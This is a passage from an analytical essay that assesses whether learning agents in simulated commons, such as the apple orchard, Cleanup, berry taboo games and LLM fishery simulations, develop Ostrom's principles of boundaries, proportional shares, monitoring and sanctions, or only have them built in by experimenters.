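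Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, as the last question of the test requires, and the agents depleted the orchard much earlier. So the beam matters, but there are several possible reasons. Agents can use it to guard a territory or punish a greedy neighbour, and it also leaves fewer agents in the orchard to pick apples. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery on the open map to this last effect. They report no control in which agents are removed at random, as often as the beam removes them, and nobody can fire. If the orchard did equally well under that control, neither boundaries nor punishment would explain the result.

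The choice of a beam complicates the coding in another way. In the laboratory grid of Janssen and colleagues, a fined player stayed in the game. Perolat and colleagues considered removal more realistic than a fine because it affects play as well as the score. One of the article's conference reviewers asked why this was more realistic and not just a different set of incentives. The question matters here because a fine doesn't free any apples for whoever imposes it, whereas the beam sends a competitor away for 25 steps. An agent can therefore profit from hitting someone who has done nothing wrong.

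Perolat and colleagues concluded that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a commons, without bargaining or other advanced mental abilities. Their game supports this for a world of apples and beams. It doesn't show whether agents would use a court if they had one, because four of the eight principles cannot be expressed in the game at all, and three others can be expressed only in part.

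### When a behaviour becomes a rule

Even the entries marked "learned" describe behaviour, not institutions. A rule in Ostrom's sense is a shared requirement with a consequence for breaking it, and a learned policy may produce the same behaviour without any such rule.

Suppose agent A fires at anyone who enters its corner of the orchard, and agent B has learned to stay out. B's network has only learned a low estimate of the reward for stepping towards that corner, and the estimate would be just as low if the corner had no apples. The result looks like property to an observer, but B has no expectation that a third agent ought to stay out too, and does nothing when one goes in. If A's beam stopped working, B would go back to the corner as soon as it discovered by accident that the apples there were safe to take.

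A villager in B's place might also go back, of course, but the neighbours would have something to say about it.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) offers definitions that make the distinction easier to apply. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a population-wide convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite.

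These definitions do not require language. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Nobody can say exactly what the right distance is, but people notice when a stranger gets it wrong. Agents without language could therefore have norms in principle, and their inability to state them is not a fair reason to rule them out.

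They would still need sanctions that express disapproval, and in the apple game a hit is poor evidence of that because every hit also removes a competitor. Better evidence would be agents that fire at a trespasser even when they gain nothing by removing it, and that spare agents who keep to the pattern. If most of the population did this and newcomers picked it up, it could reasonably be called a norm. For the territories in the table, the evidence shows only that agents avoid places where they get hit.

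### Writing the principles in

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, built Ostrom's principles into their system as logical axioms. They wanted to engineer computer systems that share water, energy or network capacity without a central controller.

They used the Event Calculus, a formal language for working out what is true at a given time from the events so far. Their axioms determine who has the power to do what. For instance, a member has the power to vote on a motion if the ballot is open and the member has not voted yet. In one example, an agent in the role of head opens a ballot on how to divide the resource. After two agents vote for rationing and the head closes the ballot, the head must declare rationing the winner. From then on, each member may take its ration and no more.

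Pitt and colleagues kept this kind of power separate from physical ability. Any agent is able to take water from the pool, but an agent that takes more than its allocation commits an offence, which a monitor can report. The program therefore contains the "must" that the apple game lacks. It also counts each agent's offences, so penalties can increase for repeat offenders.

They did this for six of the principles:

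- A gatekeeper admits members, and persistent offenders lose their membership.
- The method of allocation can change with the state of the resource.
- Members vote on that method.
- Monitors must themselves be members.
- In the simulations, an offender loses the right to make demands for five steps, then ten, then fifteen, and after that the institution expels it.
- An agent can appeal to the head against a penalty.

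They regarded the seventh principle as automatically satisfied, because the simulation had no outside authority that could interfere. But the principle is inexpressible under the test used here, because an institution cannot have its rights recognised where there is nobody to recognise or deny them. They left nested levels for later work, defined no constitutional rules, and fixed the role of head from the start.

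In the simulations, 100 members and 20 outsiders drew on a pool that held up to 10,000 units and refilled at a changing rate. Pitt and colleagues ran each combination of principles 100 times, with up to 500 steps per run. In one set of runs, half the members were willing to take up to 20% more than their allocation, half the outsiders poached, and some members took the wrong amount by mistake.

| Principles in force | What happened | Units taken by agents, in thousands |
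|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Four in five pools were empty before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 764.5 |
| 1 to 4 | Few pools ran dry, but the institution expelled far more than 50 agents | 1,000.1 |
| 1 to 5 | No pool ran dry, and many more members stayed | 1,537.2 |
| 1 to 6 | Very few pools ran dry, and still more members stayed | 1,581.3 |

The theoretical maximum was about 2,002 thousand. Without graduated sanctions, the institution expelled an agent for its first reported offence, even if it was an honest mistake, which explains the many expulsions in the second row.

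Pitt and colleagues concluded that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. I think that claims too much. They added the principles in a fixed order, so their results don't show how an institution would do with graduated sanctions but no voting. And when all the members obeyed the rules, frequent monitoring emptied every pool before step 150. Each check used 50 units, so checking a tenth of the 100 members used 500 units a step, or 5% of a full pool. With no monitoring of members, the same institutions came within 1% of the theoretical maximum. Pitt and colleagues themselves concluded that designers have to tune monitoring to the population.

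Some of the benefits also depend on details of the program. In the runs with voting, members chose the allocation method at every step. In the runs without it, an outside manager used the same procedure but reconsidered the method only every 50 steps. Collective choice may therefore have helped only because it allowed faster reactions. The programmer also made it possible for agents that returned after a penalty to become more compliant, which makes lenient penalties look better.

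These simulations can show that a pool lasts longer when a programmer adds a principle for agents with certain habits, but they can't show that agents would discover the principle themselves, because no agent had the option of not holding a vote. Even the votes followed a formula, under which members typically preferred a queue when the pool was more than three-quarters full and rationing when it was not. The results still help in judging learning agents, because if a principle helps when it is built in, and learning agents that could adopt it never do, they have missed something useful.

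### Learning to obey

*Social and Asocial Learning in Collective Action Problems* (Lewis and Ekárt, 2017) covers a case halfway between learned and built-in principles. Lewis and Ekárt quote Pitt's remark that with a designed institution there is "no need to 'hope'" for one to evolve. They examine what happens if the institution is there from the start but the agents learn whether to comply with it.

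They built in membership, rationing, checks on 10% of the agents each round, and penalties that grew until the offender was banned and eliminated. Each agent could change its probability of complying. When agents copied the majority, the institution lasted, even if they started with a probability of only 0.1. When they mixed copying with random experiments, the institution collapsed fairly quickly, because the experiments led to offences that stayed on an agent's record permanently. The institution survived this kind of learning if it also granted pardons, so that a penalty expired after ten rounds without another detected offence.

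The agents learned to comply, but the boundaries, the ration, the monitors and the penalties were all built in. They discovered that they did better by obeying rules somebody else had written, which is much less than Ostrom's irrigators did when they wrote their own. The result also shows that a fixed institution can prevent learning, because an agent can't find out what happens when it breaks a rule if the first few attempts are fatal.

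### Agents that have read about the commons

The agents in the apple game began by acting at random, so any later behavior that resembles one of Ostrom's principles came from playing. A language model may instead be recalling what it has read, and the four questions can't be used to tell whether it is. Even if all its actions were optional and the harvest would suffer without them, the model may not have discovered anything.

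This problem affects successes much more than failures. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies language-model agents that overuse shared energy, reports that most groups in GovSim, an earlier simulation of agents sharing a renewable resource, failed to preserve it. Ignorance is unlikely to explain those failures, so knowing how a commons works evidently doesn't guarantee that a group of models will look after one.

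Some successes come directly from the prompt. In one version of GovSim, the experimenters told the agents, in effect, that the lake would be empty if everyone fished more than a certain amount, and cooperation improved. By the test, restraint that follows from such a statement is at least partly built in.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), tried to make recall less useful by hiding the payoffs. They argued that when a simulation shows how actions are rewarded, a model may retrieve a suitable strategy from its training instead of working one out. Their agents shared a fishery and chose how much effort to put in, but had to infer how effort affected results from their own catches and from what they saw of other agents. Each round they could also punish another agent at some loss to themselves, and they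 proposed and voted on a norm for the group.

Much of this was still built in. The experimenters supplied the option to punish and the voting procedure, and they gave each agent an initial belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or its selfish counterpart. The agents could decide the content of the norm for themselves. Voting did seem to help, since groups that could vote but not learn from their peers lasted 27.1 rounds on average, compared with 16.2 for groups that could do neither.

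Hiding the payoffs prevents a model from calculating the right quota in advance, but the model may still recognise a fishing story, and most stories of this kind have the same moral.

Changing how the resource grows is a better check, because a remembered moral would stay the same. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of logistic growth as on the invented pasture, with a growth rate of 0.2 in a poor lake and 0.6 in a rich one. A stock that grows this way grows fastest at half the lake's capacity, and the largest catch that can continue forever is a quarter of the growth rate times capacity. This is 5% of capacity per round in the poor lake and 15% in the rich one. Agents also had to eat a fixed amount each round, and a run ended when the first one starved. Taking less is therefore sensible in the poor lake but can starve an agent in the rich one.

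In the rich lake, groups of agents based on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds, largely regardless of whether they started with altruistic or selfish beliefs. The effort targets in GPT-4o's proposed norms hardly changed. Groups based on DeepSeek-R1 adjusted their targets early, cautiously raised them later, and often survived to the 50-round limit. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a conservative or altruistic bias in the first two models and a stronger tendency to explore in the third. One would expect this pattern if GPT-4o was applying a general maxim and DeepSeek-R1 was responding to the lake. Because the study had only ten runs per condition and used models that newer ones have since surpassed, its results are more useful for suggesting how to run the check than for drawing conclusions about language models.

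An experimenter could also disguise the setting by keeping the fishery's growth rule and payoffs but describing them as, say, computer processes drawing on a shared store of credits. If a model conserves the fish but uses up the credits, it was responding to the story. *Draining the Energy Commons* already uses a setting other than fish or pasture, but a new setting tests for recall only when the same models also play a familiar version with identical mathematics. Even then, a capable model might recognise the structure under the new names.

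For language models, an entry of "learned" needs a note on when the behaviour appeared. A quota that a model proposes in the first round, before anyone has caught a fish, cannot come from experience of that lake. If the model raises the quota after several rounds in which fish were plentiful and its neighbours were going hungry, it has learned at least the size of the quota from experience.

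## Do learning agents draw boundaries and fit their harvest to the resource?

An agent that can move, pick apples and drive others away has most of what it needs to hold a boundary or limit its own harvest. Ostrom's first two principles have therefore been a fairer test of learning agents than the rest. Cox and colleagues split each of these two principles into two parts. Boundaries can define who may use the resource or where the resource ends, and fit can mean that limits suit local conditions or that people take in proportion to what they contribute. Agents do much better on some parts than on others.

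### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues (2017) had twelve agents harvest apples on a large open map for several thousand episodes. Each episode is one game, which starts with a full orchard and runs until the restart. They tracked the group's total harvest and its sustainability, which they defined as the average step at which agents collected their apples. A group that picks steadily averages about step 500, while a group that strips the orchard early has a much lower average.

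Apples stayed plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes. The agents at first wandered at random, then gradually learned to head for the denser patches. They also tried the beam, gained nothing from it and stopped using it. The group's harvest in this period was close to its highest.

From about episode 900, every agent was so good at finding apples that together they depleted the orchard in every episode. At the worst point, no apples were left after about 500 steps. The group was now collecting less than half as many apples as when its members moved at random.

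The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. The agents had discovered that when apples are scarce, it helps to fire at a competitor and remove it before it takes the next one. They later fired when apples were less scarce, and eventually even when there were plenty. As they fired in more situations, the harvest and its sustainability rose slightly above their original levels, and the apples lasted for the whole episode.

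Perolat and colleagues explain this by the number of agents in the orchard, though it could look like a community that has learned to police itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that every agent is hit ten times in an episode. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so each agent misses 250 of the 1,000 steps, and the orchard holds nine pickers on average instead of twelve. Those nine can pick as greedily as before. Herders who kept locking one another indoors could protect a village pasture in the same way, without any rule about grazing.

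The orchard ran out much sooner in the runs without the beam, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Two later versions of the orchard give some further evidence. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), the beam fines its target but leaves it in play. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the second edition of a collection of test worlds for groups of learning agents, the beam removes its target, but apples grow back more slowly.

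| | 2017 orchard | 2018 orchard | 2022 orchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| A hit from the beam | Removes the target for 25 steps | Costs the target 50 and the shooter 1 | Removes the target for a time |
| Chance of regrowth per step, 1 apple nearby | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| The same, 3 apples nearby | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| The same, 5 apples nearby | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Selfish agents on open ground | Collapse, then recovery | No sustainable harvest | No sustainable harvest |

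"Selfish" agents here each learn only from their own reward. With fines instead of removals, they did not reach a sustainable harvest, as expected if the 2017 recovery depended on agents being absent. In the 2022 orchard they failed even with removals, perhaps because the remaining agents still picked apples faster than they grew back. The three studies also differ in their learning methods and number of agents, so this is far from a controlled comparison. Still, the recovery seems to depend on the details of one orchard, and no study shows selfish agents learning to leave apples on ground they share.

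### Turf held by force

Perolat and colleagues also tested whether an agent could keep others out of part of the orchard. They reasoned that it would need some advantage over the others, so they gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. In repeated runs, the armed agent settled in a small part of the open map and drove intruders away. It collected more apples than the others and kept its area well stocked, while the unarmed agents depleted most of the rest of the map.

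This territory counts as learned because the rules mark off no area and the armed agent could have roamed like everyone else. Outside the territory, where nobody defended the apples, the ground ended up bare. But the experimenters made the territory possible by giving that agent a monopoly on force.

In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and walls divided the map into four regions. On the basic map, each region had one entrance. A second map differed only in having denser apples in one corner, so they grew back faster there. A third map gave every region two more entrances, and a fourth had no interior walls.

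Harvests were more unequal where it was easier to keep others out. With four regions and twelve agents, at least eight agents had no region of their own, and the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up on the basic map, but never on the map with the rich corner. Where regions had several entrances or no walls, learning to guard first gave no such advantage.

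The agents also ended up using the beam more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues estimated what an agent would earn with a policy that uses the beam and with one that doesn't, varying how many of the other agents used each. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent earned more with the beam whatever the others did, so one would expect all twelve to use it. Yet the group collected the most when only five did. Villagers in this position might agree to limit who carries a weapon, but these agents cannot make such an agreement.

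Keeping intruders out is only part of what Ostrom meant by a boundary. The members of the Törbel association kept strangers off the alpine pasture but still had to share it among themselves, and Ostrom's communities managed their commons without making them private property. A lone agent behind a door has no one to share with, so it has privatized its part of the commons. *Melting Pot 2.0* describes this as converting one hard multi-agent problem into several easier single-agent problems.

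### Turf by agreement

People in a similar simulated world have divided the space while still sharing the resource as a group. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), participants harvested a renewable resource spread over a computer screen, in real time and with open access in all three rounds. (TURF stands for territorial use rights in fisheries.) Participants who could not communicate depleted the resource quickly, round after round. When participants could talk face to face, they informally agreed to divide the space and slow the harvest.

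The silent participants therefore resemble the agents in the middle of their training. Perolat and colleagues cite this experiment as a case of territories emerging spontaneously in the laboratory. This is fair in that the participants worked out their own arrangements, but they did so by talking, which the agents cannot do. In the same conversations they also agreed on where to harvest and how fast, whereas an agent in the orchard has to secure a territory before it benefits from restraint.

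Some participants had been in an earlier experiment that used private property to control harvesting. They were better at creating rules, but largely copied the private-property system they already knew. Newcomers needed an extra round to reach the same level of resource use, and came up with a wide variety of new rules. The newcomers' rules are better evidence of discovery, because even people can divide a resource into private plots by remembering an experimenter's design.

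In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), participants could invest in replacing open access with private property, and half of them did. Agents in the apple game can take possession of a corner but have no way to buy a rule that makes it their property.

Perolat and colleagues compare their game with several field cases, including the Maine lobster industry, which the anthropologist James Acheson and the economist Roy Gardner studied. Fishers from the same harbour treat a stretch of sea as their own. They may damage traps that outsiders set there or cut them loose, although state law gives them no right to do so. Maine's fishers therefore also hold territory partly by force, so force alone does not distinguish them from the agents.

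Unlike the armed agent, the fishers hold their territory as a group. A newcomer needs a state licence and must also win acceptance from the people who already fish out of the harbour. Once accepted, he fishes among them, and the boundaries they defend against other harbours protect his traps too. In the apple game, the armed agent defends its corner alone against all eleven others.

### Two agents and two doors

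The smallest commons with a boundary would have two members who share a stock and keep everyone else out. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built almost exactly this. They already knew that selfish agents ruin an open orchard, and that an agent in a room with one entrance can learn to repel invaders and then to harvest sustainably, because the future apples will be its own. In a world called Partnership, they gave each room two entrances, so that two agents have to defend it together. Each has to guard one door and trust the other to guard well and not take too many apples.

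Preliminary work had shown that the best agents of the time had great difficulty learning this. Leibo and colleagues wanted to test how well an agent works with a good partner, but therefore had no good partners to test it with.

The researchers created boundaries by taking away reward during training whenever an agent crossed an invisible line down the middle of the room. The agents learned to treat the line as a wall. Each then had half a room with a single door, a problem it could already solve. The test had no penalty, but the agents still kept to their own side and guarded their own door.

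An observer who saw only the test would see two neighbours respecting a common boundary and defending it on both sides. This is about the best imitation of Ostrom's first principle in these worlds, but the experimenters built it in. Leibo and colleagues say that these agents do not truly understand trust.

Agents can also be trained on shared rewards. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, agents trained this way did better in Partnership and in the open orchard than agents trained only on their own rewards. But sharing rewards removes the conflict between the agents, so this result doesn't show how agents with separate interests could resolve one.

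The basic entry for the boundary around users is "built in", because nobody can join or leave. (Votes to expel a member belong under rule-making.) Two agents could still form a small group by sharing a room and keeping the others out. Partnership allows this, but selfish agents have not reliably learned to do it.

Agents do better with the boundary around the resource. They have learned to hold private territories when only one of them had the beam, or when walls left a single door to guard. In the walled maps, though, the experimenter set the boundary and the agents learned only to defend it. Several agents could accept a boundary and defend it for one another, but they have not learned to do so.

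### Restraint alone and in company

Perolat and colleagues trained a lone agent on a map so small that one agent could ruin it by picking carelessly. An agent moving at random there sometimes takes every apple. The trained agent learned to harvest sustainably, following a route close to the best possible one.

The twelve agents on the large map used the same learning method but did not learn to hold back. *Melting Pot 2.0* gives the likely reason. A lone agent will collect whatever grows back, so it has no incentive to take the last apple in a patch until near the end of an episode. When other agents are nearby, one of them may take the apple first, and an agent that held back then loses both the apple and the patch.

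Because thin patches grow back slowly, a good policy is to pick from dense patches and spare thin ones. Hughes and colleagues add that agents in their orchard must leave the apples that link one patch to another. Restraint by some agents isn't enough if others keep stripping patches. *Melting Pot 2.0* and *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) both recommend driving such agents away. The 2024 paper applies the 2022 orchard scenario to agents based on language models.

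The resource users Ostrom studied fitted both their habits and their rules to the place, as with the rotation of fishing sites at Alanya. Agents in an orchard could take turns too. *Melting Pot 2.0* says that this could produce as large a harvest as private territories, with less inequality, but that its researchers had never seen agents learn it spontaneously. The paper notes that taking turns would require a great deal of trust. An agent that leaves a good patch has to expect the next agent to preserve it and give it back.

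Turn-taking by itself would not have earned a higher score on their main measure either, because that measure is the average harvest per agent, however the apples are distributed. A researcher who compared learning methods only by this average could overlook the one that produced turn-taking like that of the Alanya fishers.

A learned policy may not adapt to new conditions as a local rule can. The Melting Pot agents trained separately in each world for a billion steps and stopped learning before the tests. A policy that suits one orchard may be useless in another where apples grow at a different rate. By contrast, irrigators on the *acequias* of Taos change how they share water when a drought comes. Some of the language-model groups in Gupta and colleagues' fisheries came closer to the irrigators by adjusting their fishing effort to a rich lake.

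Agents therefore learn limits that suit local conditions when they have the resource, or a defended part of it, to themselves. Selfish reinforcement learners that share the resource could adopt such limits but do not learn to. Some groups of language models have learned to adjust the size of the harvest, although the option to propose and vote on a target was built in.

### Who cleans the river?

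In the orchard, apples grow without any work, so nobody can take in proportion to what they contribute. Hughes and colleagues added work in a second game called Cleanup. Five agents collect apples from a field, which gets its water from a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river, and the more there is, the fewer apples grow. When waste covers 40% of the river, it stops building up and no apples grow. Every episode starts at that level, so nobody can eat until somebody has cleaned the river.

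Cleaning the river earns no reward, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. As an invented example, suppose an agent misses out on 20 apples while cleaning, and its work makes 50 more grow, which all five agents share equally. The group gains 30 apples overall, but the cleaner gets only 10 in return for the 20 it missed. Each agent would therefore do better to let someone else clean.

The cleaning each agent does could still come to match what it eats in this game. Agents could take turns at the river, or use their beam to fine those who eat without having cleaned. The selfish agents in Hughes and colleagues' experiments learned no arrangement that worked well for the group. When the experimenters altered agents' rewards to penalize getting ahead of others, the group produced a large harvest, but two of the five agents did the steady cleaning.

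Two may be a sensible number of cleaners. In the seven-player version of the game in *Melting Pot 2.0*, apples grow best for the group when two agents clean at the same time, and sending everyone to the river would waste labour. But the same two agents keep cleaning, and Leibo and colleagues note that the result is more equal if all the agents take turns.

Hughes and colleagues measured how equally rewards were distributed and how much waste the group removed, but neither measure shows whether each agent's rewards were proportional to its work. If all five agents collect 100 apples each, the rewards are perfectly equal even if two of the agents did all the cleaning. A test of proportionality would have to compare each agent's apples with its own share of the cleaning. Ostrom could make such a comparison for the Philippine *zanjeras* because she knew their shares of both the work and the water.

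In *Melting Pot 2.0*, only agents trained on shared rewards learned to do significantly better than random ones in Cleanup. Sharing rewards gives an agent a reason to clean, but every agent receives the same reward however much work it does. This can even teach an agent to stay idle, because its reward still rises when the others work.

A fairer arrangement appears in some of the tests, where the researchers supplied a population of agents that alternate between cleaning for 200 steps and eating for 200. The agents under test have to detect this pattern and clean while the others eat. Because the researchers built in the alternation, these tests show only whether the agents can adapt to it.

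Proportional shares may not be enough to sustain a group, even when the experimenter imposes them. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates individuals in a network, each at the centre of a small resource pool. An individual either contributes to its own pool and those of its neighbours or free rides by contributing nothing. The pools grow, and a sharing rule divides them among their members. Individuals then change strategy according to how well contributors and free riders around them do.

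Oin and colleagues compared three sharing rules and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one individual has nearly everything.

| Sharing rule | Level of cooperation | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Nearly 0 | Not comparable, since resources also fell to nearly 0 |
| Shares in proportion to contribution | About 0.5 | About 0.65 |
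| Shares set by a learning planner | Nearly 1 | About 0.3 |

With equal shares, free riders received as much from a pool as contributors did, and cooperation collapsed. Proportional shares did better, which agrees with the strong support for proportionality in the field studies. But they also produced great inequality, because individuals with more resources contributed more and so received more, while those who fell below a minimum could not contribute and received nothing.

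The planner is a separate program trained by reinforcement learning to divide each pool. The results in the last row come from 200-step tests on networks in which a few individuals have far more neighbours than the rest. Oin and colleagues analysed what the planner was doing and found that a simpler rule came close to it. This rule keeps poorly connected individuals from falling into poverty, rewards contributions from those with a middling number of neighbours, and redistributes from the best connected. It suits local conditions better than a single formula for everyone.

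Agents in Cleanup could take in proportion to what they contribute, but they have not learned to. Where an experimenter writes the sharing rule, proportionality is built in. The planner did learn a good rule, but it is an outside manager with power over every pool. The individuals under its rule have no say in it, and one that gets too little can only stop contributing.

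## Do learning agents watch one another, and who pays for it?

A limit on fishing does little good if nobody notices when somebody exceeds it. Under Ostrom's fourth principle, users monitor one another or supervise the people who do, and good rules often make this take little extra effort. A Valencian farmer waiting for his turn to irrigate has to be at his gate anyway, and he has a personal reason to watch the farmer ahead of him because he gets the water next.

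Watching is rarely this convenient. Someone may have to walk the canal at night, or accuse a neighbour and live with the consequences, while everyone benefits.

### Why policing doesn't pay

Suppose, as an invented example, that five irrigators share a canal and one of them sees an outsider stealing from it. Reporting the theft costs him 1 unit of effort and saves 4 units of water, which all five share equally. The group gains 3 units overall. But the irrigator who makes the report gets back only 0.8 of the 1 unit it cost him, and the others get 0.8 each for nothing. All five would rather leave the job to someone else. This is second-order free riding: leaving others to pay for watching and punishing while enjoying the order that results. (First-order free riding is taking too much water, or skipping the work on the canal.)

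If a user gives up *c* units to report a theft, and the report saves *b* units shared equally among *N* users, the group is better off whenever *b* > *c*, but a selfish user reports only if *b*/*N* > *c*. With five users, if reporting takes 1 unit, selfish users don't report thefts of between 1 and 5 units, even though the group would gain from a report. In a village of 600, the upper limit is 600 units.

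A reinforcement learner also has difficulty learning to punish because it loses reward immediately, while any benefit comes later, as apples that it may never connect with the punishment. If its first few attempts bring a loss and no visible gain, it will learn to stop punishing.

The group could punish those who fail to punish, but that also places a burden on someone. People do have expectations of this kind. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* uses the term "metanorms" for informal rules about how to enforce norms, and notes that they differ substantially between societies. One society might expect anyone who sees a theft to speak up, while another might expect witnesses to stay out of it. Villages can also share the cost of a guard, or arrange their rules so that the person with the most to lose from a violation is best placed to notice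 it.

The selfish agents in Perolat and colleagues' orchard did learn to use their beam, but they are not an exception. Removing a competitor left more apples for the shooter, so self-interest explains their behavior, as it does that of the farmer at his gate.

### When the program does the watching

Before anyone can punish an offender, somebody has to find out what he did. Simulations often give agents this information. In the apple game, an agent sees everyone in its window without having to patrol. Hughes and colleagues went further and showed every agent, at each step, a running total of every other agent's recent rewards.

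*A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) simulates a water plant with four controllers, each of which opens or closes a valve. The plant starts with 0.5 units of water, an open valve draws 0.025 units per step, and the episode ends if the water runs out. In most versions, the designers connect the controllers in a network and pass each one some combination of its neighbours' observations, actions and policies. A controller's observation includes how much water it has piped so far, so a controller that receives its neighbours' observations knows exactly how much they have taken.

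The controllers can't do much with this knowledge, because they can't punish anyone. Most of the systems remained inefficient even when no controller could do better by changing its own behaviour. The clearest success came when controllers exchanged learned messages and the designers also counted the neighbours' rewards towards each controller's own, so shared information was only part of the solution.

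### Fines from agents that dislike being behind

In Hughes and colleagues' simulated orchard, five selfish agents failed to harvest sustainably, even though each could give up one apple's worth of reward to fine another agent 50. We would expect this if each agent left the fining to others, which is called second-order free riding, but the agents may also have failed to connect fines with later harvests.

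Hughes and colleagues then changed the rewards, using a model of inequity aversion that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people. An agent that dislikes being behind receives

*u* = *r* − α*L*/(*N* − 1),

where *r* is its ordinary reward and *N* is the number of agents. To find *L*, one takes every agent that is ahead of this one and adds up their leads, measured in the running totals, in which older rewards gradually fade. The best results came with α = 5. (A mirror-image term, which penalises being ahead, produced the two steady cleaners in the river game.)

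A calculation shows why such an agent punishes. Suppose one neighbour's running total is 8 above the agent's own, and the other three neighbours are level with the agent. The agent loses 5 × 8/4 = 10 at every step. If it fires, the fine wipes out the neighbour's lead. The agent loses 1 for firing, which also puts it 1 behind the other three and adds a loss of 5 × 3/4 = 3.75. Its loss falls from 10 to 4.75 immediately, without waiting for apples to grow back.

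One such agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, but the benefit disappeared when the experimenters delayed the penalty for being behind. The agents collected many more apples than selfish ones did, but their policing wasted huge amounts of reward in fines. In the river game, agents of this kind did no better than selfish ones. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent in the orchard can avoid fines by harvesting less, but fines don't directly make cleaning the river more attractive.

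The agents learned whom to chase and when to fire, but the designers supplied both the information and the motive. That motive is a poor match for law enforcement because it responds to wealth, not wrongdoing. In another of the designers' experiments, two players had apples in separate rooms, one with twice as many as the other. The poorer player could press a button that removed whatever the richer one had not yet collected. Agents given an aversion to being behind pressed it, although they gained no apples and the richer player had broken no rule.

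### A bounty on offenders

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents for punishing. Eight agents at a time, from a population of twelve, look for berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, and from then on every berry is worth 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one poisoned it.

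A taboo can help, because it replaces a distant harm with an immediate one. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it marked by a change of colour, but it can't see the mark itself. Any of them can then hit it with a beam, which removes the mark. The payoffs from a hit depend on whether the target is marked.

| Target | Shooter | Target's loss | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
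| Unmarked | −20 | 35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | 35 | −20 |

The shooter always loses 20 points for using the beam. If the target has a mark, the shooter also collects the 35 points that the target loses, for a net gain of 15, almost as much as four healthy berries give. The offender in effect pays the shooter, as some offenders in Ostrom's Japanese villages paid those who caught them.

The experimenters compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with both that taboo and one on a harmless berry. They called the second taboo a "silly rule", like the many human rules about food and clothing that have no obvious material purpose. One would expect it to waste time, since agents have to avoid harmless food and punish each other for eating it.

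Agents in all three conditions first learned not to hit unmarked agents, since doing so was a pure loss. Those with no taboo gave up punishing soonest, and they never learned to avoid the poison. In the groups with taboos, agents hit marked agents more often as their aim improved. They started to avoid taboo berries only after this, which makes sense because an agent can't learn that a berry leads to punishment until the others are good at punishing.

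Early on, groups with two taboos ate more forbidden berries than groups with one, so their agents had more offenders to practise hitting. Later, their consumption of forbidden berries fell faster and ended up lower, even though they had twice as many kinds to avoid. They also avoided the poison better throughout. Some groups with one taboo relapsed into hitting innocent agents, but no group with two taboos did.

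In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) explain the result by a difference between enforcing and obeying. An agent enforces every taboo in the same way, by finding a marked agent and hitting it, so practice with a silly rule also prepares it to enforce an important one. Agents have to learn to obey each taboo separately, because avoiding a harmless purple berry doesn't teach them to avoid a poisonous pink one. But every taboo becomes easier to learn once agents have become better at enforcing.

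The silly rule also had drawbacks, and in the 2020 experiments it increased the group's total reward only in the middle stages of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and corrected for the number of comparisons, the advantage was statistically significant in the third and fourth. They also varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison worked. The silly rule tended to help more in crowded worlds and with harder learning problems, though the benefit did not rise steadily.

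This has limited bearing on the commons. The berries grow back so readily that agents hardly compete for them, and the 2022 article states that there is no common-pool resource problem. The important taboo protects an agent from its own mistake in what it eats, whereas a fishing limit requires someone to give up a catch for the benefit of others, which is harder to teach.

The experiment also leaves out second-order free riding, because the bounty lets agents gain by punishing. None of the three conditions combines marks with a beam that earns no bounty, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would have punished offenders without a reward. The agents learned to enforce a law built into the program, against offenders that the program had identified. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the law and private individuals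 enforced it. A bounty can even make enforcers benefit from crime, since an agent that earns 15 points per offender collects fewer points when there are fewer offenders.

### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents have to learn for themselves what counts as an offence. Whenever one agent is in a position to hit another with its beam, the program adds to a public record what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding back as approval.

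Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates from an image how likely the group is to punish what it shows. The agent then receives an extra reward according to its own classifier:

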